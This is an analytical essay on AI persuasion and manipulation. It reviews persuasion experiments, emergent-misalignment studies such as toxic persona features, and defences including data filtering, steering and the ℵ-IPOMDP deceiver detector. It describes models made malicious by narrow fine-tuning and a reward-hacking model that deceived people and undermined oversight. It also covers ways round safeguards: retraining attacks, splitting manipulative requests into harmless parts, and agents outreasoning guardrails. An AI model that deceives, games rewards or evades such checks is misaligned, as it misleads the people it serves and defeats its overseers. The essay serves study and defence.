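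The network only predicted opinion changes, and a few lines of code used its estimates to influence people. Training the predictor to be honest would not have prevented this, because the code works better when the estimates are accurate. Who has the predictor, or the transcripts needed to build one, does make a difference. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run this research, does not let its researchers share such transcripts with outsiders, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help others train persuasive models.

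### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, without being told whether their partner was a person. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The table gives results in points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

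| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for the same charity.

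When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. The participants were also volunteers who talked to strangers and had nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. The results are therefore weak evidence about fraud, where the victim may lose a great deal and has more reason to be suspicious.

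### Volume or a model of the reader

This advantage may have little to do with modelling minds. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters with help from the AI that had beaten them, which cut AI's lead to 4.1 points. When they also limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

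The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

The 2025 study also found that tailoring added little. Giving models information about a person's views or background, or training them on it, raised their effect by an average of 0.43 points, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Telling models to provide information raised their effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. If dense information accounts for most of the persuasion, nested models may not be the source of the danger, and a system with many facts and only a crude model of its reader could still be very persuasive.

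That conclusion may go too far. The comparison measured what a file on the reader adds to a conversation in which the model could already respond to what the reader wrote, so it didn't compare a system that models the reader with one that doesn't. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model in one test and 52% more persuasive in another. That gain could come from adapting to the reader, but also from having more time to supply facts.

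Making more claims may also compensate for knowing less about the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who hear more claims may be more likely to hear one that suits them. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of being one that would change a given reader's mind. With 12 claims, the chance of including at least one such claim is $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$, and with 37 claims it is about 85%. A persuader who knew the reader well could choose a single claim that would work. If this explanation is right, a nested model would matter most where messages have to be short, as in a text about a car.

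But AI systems limited to human-length text did no better than coached people, so the experiment is no evidence that they were unusually good at working out what readers think. Human persuaders who said they had relied on their partner's values, on stories or on listening did no better than those who relied mainly on facts. This agrees with the MindGames results, in which human and AI persuaders rarely planned around what another person believed. The evidence so far suggests that someone misusing a predictor to influence many trusting readers would gain more from its knowledge of the world than from its model of minds. None of these studies covers suspicious readers with something to lose, for whom reasoning about what the reader suspects should help a persuader most.

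### When a character drives the system's own answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly towards ordinary users, even when nobody is trying to misuse it. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

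*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with both right and wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training on right answers didn't. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

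Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They trained the autoencoder on the model's activity as the model processed some of its original training text, then checked which of 2.1 million features had become more active after the bad training.

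The "toxic persona" feature had the most control over misalignment. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models removed most of the malice. In a large collection of web text, the passages that activated the feature most strongly were mostly quotes from morally questionable characters. Several of the other strong features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

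Their explanation is that the model learns many characters in order to predict text, and that later training strengthens whichever characters make the new examples more likely. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a model starts out a million times more confident that its replies should come from a competent helper than from a malicious character. The helper writes flawed code 5% of the time and the malicious character 50% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds on the malicious character by 10, so six of them make the two equally likely. Each sound example multiplies the odds by $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$. If a fraction $f$ of the examples are flawed, the malicious character gains ground only when

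$$f \ln 10 > (1 - f)\ln 1.9, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad f > 0.22.$$

Wang and colleagues found thresholds of this sort. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code the figure was 75%. The calculation doesn't fully match real training, since the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, where the calculation predicts a decline. It also doesn't explain why the character is malicious rather than careless. A careless character who wrote flawed code half the time would gain probability just as quickly, so the result depends on how probable each character was under the model beforehand.

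### What later studies found

Anthropic researchers found related evidence using what they called persona vectors. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they compared a model's internal activity when it was told to be evil with its activity when it was told to be kind, and used the difference as a measure of character. Narrow training moved models along such vectors, and this movement could account for their misaligned answers.

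In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. The bad training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the characters users invent to get round a model's rules. It weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Amplifying single features in well-behaved models made up to 62% of answers misaligned. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

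Other results suggest that the idea of one hidden character is too simple. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained the same model on six kinds of harmful material. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart, so that other characters change along with the assistant's.

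The training method matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which training a small set of weights added to a model drew on the existing persona, while full training on the same data did not. In another experiment it discusses, researchers steered a smaller model away from the persona during training, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. Each condition had only one training run, so the figures may be unreliable, but they are a reason not to assume that steering a model away from a bad persona always helps.

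*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects to explaining the spread of bad behaviour in terms of characters, and tries to explain it instead by how similar the training examples look to the original model. If that account is right, "toxic persona" may be only a label for a group of related texts. The practical concern would remain, because a model that had learned to predict those texts would still contain something that narrow training can bring out.

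The larger weakness of this evidence is that the character in these studies is a poor manipulator. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil villain, and a fraudster who wrote that way would put off most victims. The feature captures tone and moral character, but the OpenAI study does not show that it includes beliefs about what a reader believes. This kind of misalignment is also easy to reverse. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in a model trained on insecure code.

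In the same paper, Wang and colleagues examined a model whose training had led it to cheat on coding tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but it deceived people and undermined oversight more often than before, and its toxic persona feature was more active. This result is less dramatic but closer to the real worry, because a skilled manipulator would also pass a test for open malice.

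### Whether the results apply to a predictor

Bengio and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They argue that a language model takes on a character because its prompt or training examples evoke a particular kind of person. The models in these experiments had also learned to act as assistants. A predictor trained on communication acts would never have to speak in anyone's voice. It would learn that a character in a novel made a threat, and it wouldn't later be trained to continue it. Consequence-invariant training would also not reward it for the effects of its answers.

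A finding by Wang and colleagues weakly supports this reply. They report that further training on human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned, whereas artificial bad advice caused it in every field they tried. But the human-written data were benign, so the difference may come from the content of the examples rather than from who wrote them.

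The features also came from learning to predict text. A predictor that has to explain why villains and fraudsters say what they say will need representations of them, whether or not its data mark their words as acts of communication. It is still unknown whether anything could connect those representations to the probabilities the predictor itself assigns.

The hazard could arise from mistakes in contextualization, for example if the program wrongly records several thousand of a company's false statements as plain facts. In the bad-advice experiments, training on wrong answers about one subject changed a model's behaviour on others. A predictor might learn that the "facts" in its data come from a source that misleads people, and start giving misleading probabilities on unrelated subjects. This would be harder to notice than malicious text, because a reader can't tell from a probability of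 5% alone whether it is misleading. No one has tested whether this happens.

### A comparison that could settle it

Researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same documents, one on the raw text and the other on contextualized statements. They would then train copies of the contextualized network on 6,000 false claims about car maintenance. One copy would get the claims as plain facts, and another would get them as things a mechanic wrote. A third copy would get true facts for comparison. One copy of the raw-text network would get the same false claims as ordinary text, and another would get them as an assistant's answers to users.

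Afterwards, the researchers would check every network's probabilities on subjects such as medicine and law. If the reply is right, the copy that learned what a mechanic wrote should change its predictions about mechanics but not about cars. The copy that learned false facts should become less accurate about cars and stay accurate on other subjects. If learned characters are a hazard even for predictors, this second copy's errors should spread to other subjects and tend towards answers that would harm anyone who relied on them. Testing the raw-text network again after assistant training, and again after training on human feedback, would help show whether the harm comes from imitating people, answering them or pleasing them.

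A second test would use the chemical plant example. Before the press conference, the predictor gave a 77% chance that the spokesperson would say the plant was safe and a 40% chance that it was safe. Researchers could find the features that represent manipulative speakers and amplify them. If the predictor keeps what characters say separate from its own answers, the 77% might rise but the 40% should not change. If the 40% also rose, and by more than when researchers amplified unrelated features by the same amount, the model of a manipulator would be affecting the predictor's own estimates. Amplifying a feature by hand is artificial, so this result would show only that the connection exists. Researchers would still need the training experiment to find out whether ordinary errors could activate it.

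Neither test covers misuse. To test for it, researchers could have the same simple program choose messages with help from each network, then measure the messages' effect on volunteers, using a harmless topic. Some volunteers could be told that the messages may be misleading and lose money if they believe a false one. If the contextualized predictor helps the program as much as the raw-text model does, changing the training data will not have reduced the risk of misuse, and protection will depend on who can query the system and what it is allowed to answer.

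## Whether a predictor can do without models of manipulators

If a learned model of a manipulator is dangerous when misused, the simplest precaution is not to build one. Developers could remove manipulative text before training, or suppress what the network has learned from it afterwards. But a system without a model of how fraudsters think may predict their messages badly and fail to recognise them, which would make it a poor guardrail. Whether to take these precautions depends on how much of the manipulator model developers can remove and what other capabilities the system would lose.

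### Removing a subject from the training text

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the text they used to train language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

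The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about hazardous biology, they did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers. It was also hard to teach them this material afterward, even with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it. Attackers usually need no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

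O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used 24,453 documents from a project whose datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000.

Filtered models still answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained network's internal activity on harmful examples, made the models worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the passage in the prompt.

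### Why manipulation is harder to filter

The same sentence can be a trick from one seller and plain information from another, so manipulative text can't be identified by its wording alone. To filter it out of the training data and build a predictor without a model of manipulators, developers would need such a model themselves to judge what each writer was trying to do.

Manipulation also appears in many kinds of writing. Novels have con artists, newspapers report fraud trials, judges quote letters used to deceive victims, and people complain online about the friend who talked them into a loan. Suppose that 10 million of 500 million documents show manipulation, and that a filter finds 95% of them. The filter would remove many documents that warn about manipulation, and it would still miss 500,000 documents, about 20 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in trying to teach their models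 hazardous biology.

Even a perfect filter would leave most of what a manipulator needs to know in the training data. Ordinary text describes teachers who expect pupils to misread a question and friends who plan surprise parties, and both act on what someone else believes. A network can learn from such text how words change beliefs, and a user could supply the rest by putting three scam letters and a description of the victim in the prompt. Scam letters are much easier to find than expert biology texts, since most people have some in their spam folder.

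O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training text works for precise knowledge found in a small part of it, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Manipulation involves some precise knowledge, such as how a particular invoice fraud works, but it mostly combines a broad tendency with an ordinary understanding of people.

Filtering can still affect a tendency somewhat. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed most discussion of AI from the training text, then asked the model which of two actions an AI assistant would take in situations that tempted it to deceive people or seek power. A model trained on unfiltered text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model. Without filtering, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced the rate to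 9%. On questions that the invented documents didn't cover, filtering reduced the rate from 40% to 22%, and adding the documents reduced it to 6%.

Adding good examples changed the model's choices more than removing bad ones did. But choosing between two listed actions takes no skill at persuasion, and a model could do well on this test even if it were able to deceive someone.

### When toxic text makes toxicity easier to suppress

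Removing bad text can also make bad behaviour harder to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, explain this by how a network stores what it learns. It usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions for, so the directions it uses for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

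$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Pushing the network's activity 10 units along $v_i$ therefore also moves it by $10\,\mathcal{E}_i$ along the direction that overlaps most. In a tiny network, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of them.

Li and colleagues then trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. They suppressed toxicity with steering, which finds the directions in a model's internal activity associated with toxic text and pushes the activity away from them as the model writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

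| Steering | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text much better. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxicity but raised its loss by 0.61, a large increase. The benefit of adding more toxic text began to shrink above 10%.

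A result from Tice and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave all their models the same further training to be helpful and safe. Afterwards, a model whose original training text included extra documents about misbehaving AI systems was less misaligned than one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that the extra examples may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

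This is less clear for nested models. Toxicity is largely a property of a passage, so one direction can capture much of it. A nested model is a set of relations, such as what the seller thinks the customer believes about the rival, and these can change with every message. A network might well have a direction for "this writer means to mislead". More examples of fraud could make that direction cleaner, because the network's training data would also include many honest writers who think about their readers.

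Suppressing it might then stop a model from writing like a fraudster, much as suppressing the toxic persona feature removed most of the malice from misaligned models. But the model could still work out what a customer will believe, an ability it also needs for honest writing. A user could ask the model what the customer will believe and write the lie himself. More fraud in the training text wouldn't separate the skill of deceiving people from that of explaining things to them, because the two are mostly the same.

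### What a detector has to understand

Filtering a kind of text out of training data can make a model worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text from two large training datasets made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at identifying it. Li and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as they added toxic text. Steering has an advantage here because developers can apply it to the copy of a network that is used to write text and leave it off in a copy that is used to judge it.

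The loss could be worse for manipulation, because a judge often can't recognise it from the words alone. In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues want a predictor to estimate the probability that each action an AI agent proposes would cause harm. Such a guardrail seems to need to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

Suppose an agent that handles a company's email proposes telling a supplier, "Our auditors have a question about your last invoice." The sentence may be true. The guardrail has to predict what the supplier will conclude from it in order to detect that it is meant to frighten the supplier into accepting late payment. An agent that reasons one step further than the guardrail could choose sentences whose effects the guardrail would not predict.

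By this argument, developers of guardrails would have to build models of manipulation as good as those of the most capable agents, which is what critics of such models fear.

### Catching a deceiver without understanding the trick

Alon and colleagues offer a way to lower that standard with their ℵ-IPOMDP method (named after the Hebrew letter aleph). In their repeated ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, the method lets the player with the shallower theory of mind detect when the other's behaviour fits no type it can model, and then defend itself.

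The game lasts 12 rounds, and in each one a sender offers a receiver an amount between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. The receiver is at level 1 (Alon and colleagues number each level one lower) and can imagine only senders who model nobody. One such sender makes random offers, and two others bargain, starting low and raising their offers after refusals. Refusing can raise a bargainer's later offers but has no effect on a random sender's, so a receiver who thinks the sender is random accepts every offer.

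A level-2 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which a bargainer would almost never make, and then offers very little. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't expose the trick, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any series of offers. The probability that it offers 0.6 and then 0.2 eleven times is $(1/11)^{12}$, the same as for a series that looks mixed.

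The ℵ-IPOMDP adds two checks on the series as a whole. It simulates many games for each type of sender that the receiver can imagine and compares them with what has happened.

1. It compresses the series of offers with gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files. Repetitive series shrink more than random ones, so the receiver rules out a type if the real series shrinks much more or much less than that type's simulated ones.
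2. It adds up the money the receiver has earned and rules out a type if the total is far from what that type's simulated games produce. Twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The series above adds up to 2.8, which is almost three standard deviations too low.

A type that fails either check stays ruled out for the rest of the game. If no types are left, the receiver abandons its model of the sender and refuses every further offer. Refusing costs both players money, but the threat deters a sender that can foresee it. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the receiver instead chooses the move whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

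With the checks in place, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and be more generous to avoid setting off an alarm. It knew how the checks worked and took as much as they allowed.

The main problem was false alarms. With strict settings, the receiver often mistook a truly random sender for a fraud and refused its offers, which gained nothing because a random sender doesn't respond to refusals. Against one of the deceptive senders, some settings reduced the receiver's own earnings by more than half. No setting worked best against every sender.

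The same trade-off would affect a check on messages. Suppose one message in 1,000 is manipulative, and the check catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 9 manipulative ones and about 100 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. If false alarms were independent across messages, about 11% of honest 12-message conversations would trigger at least one. Some false alarms could do harm, because the check might flag a bank's genuine warning that someone is emptying an account, which is also an unusual message.

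The method also needs a series of actions and some measure of what the receiver has gained or lost, so it is of little use against a first email that asks for one large payment. The ℵ-IPOMDP is therefore good evidence, at least in long exchanges, against the claim that a defender must always match a deceiver's depth. To judge a single message or explain what is wrong with it, a guardrail probably still needs some model of the sender.

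### Four ways to limit the model

Developers could filter the training text, suppress what the network learned, cap how deeply it models authors, or keep the full model and restrict what people can ask it. None of the filtering or steering studies measured skill at manipulation, so the comparison below relies on judgement.

| Option | What prediction loses | What detection loses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter manipulative text | A lot for fraud, negotiation and fiction, little for recipes and manuals | Probably a lot, as with toxicity |
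| Suppress after training | Little with weak steering, more with strong | Nothing, if the copy that judges is left unsteered |
| Cap depth | Little on average, more for carefully planned deception | Lies that depend on reasoning above the cap, unless they look abnormal |
| Keep the model and restrict queries | Nothing | Nothing for people who have access |

In an I-POMDP, capping depth takes one setting, but a trained network has no such setting. It is also hard to choose a useful cap. A cap at level 2 costs little, since most people stop there, but it leaves in the seller who invents a rival. A cap at level 1 excludes her, and the predictor then treats her message as true. In the earlier example, it would give "he's just cancelled, can you still come today?" a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.37. The average cost on that one reply is

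$$0.37 \ln\frac{0.37}{0.10} + 0.63 \ln\frac{0.63}{0.90} \approx 0.26 \text{ nats}.$$

Worse, a cap low enough to exclude models of manipulators also prevents the predictor from recognising a very simple lie. When the reply arrived, the predictor could not conclude that there had never been a rival, because it had no hypothesis in which a seller lies.

Keeping the model and restricting queries preserves both prediction and detection, so safety depends entirely on the restrictions. The guardrail in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues checks answers one at a time, so a user can split a request for manipulation into harmless-looking parts. The user could ask how many buyers believe an advert that gives a specific hour, what makes buyers suspicious, and how people behave when they are short of time. A market researcher might ask the same questions, so there would be little reason to withhold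 any of the answers.

For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dangerous facts out of a model and letting only trusted users look them up in a separate database. That wouldn't work for manipulation, because the ability to predict what people will believe isn't a list of facts that a developer can store elsewhere.

Restrictions on queries also stop working if a developer publishes the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because anyone can then run the network without those restrictions. They could also turn off the steering. Filtering is the only one of the four methods with good evidence that it resists such tampering, but it is the least suited to manipulation. A developer whose system predicts manipulators well therefore has a strong reason to keep the weights private.
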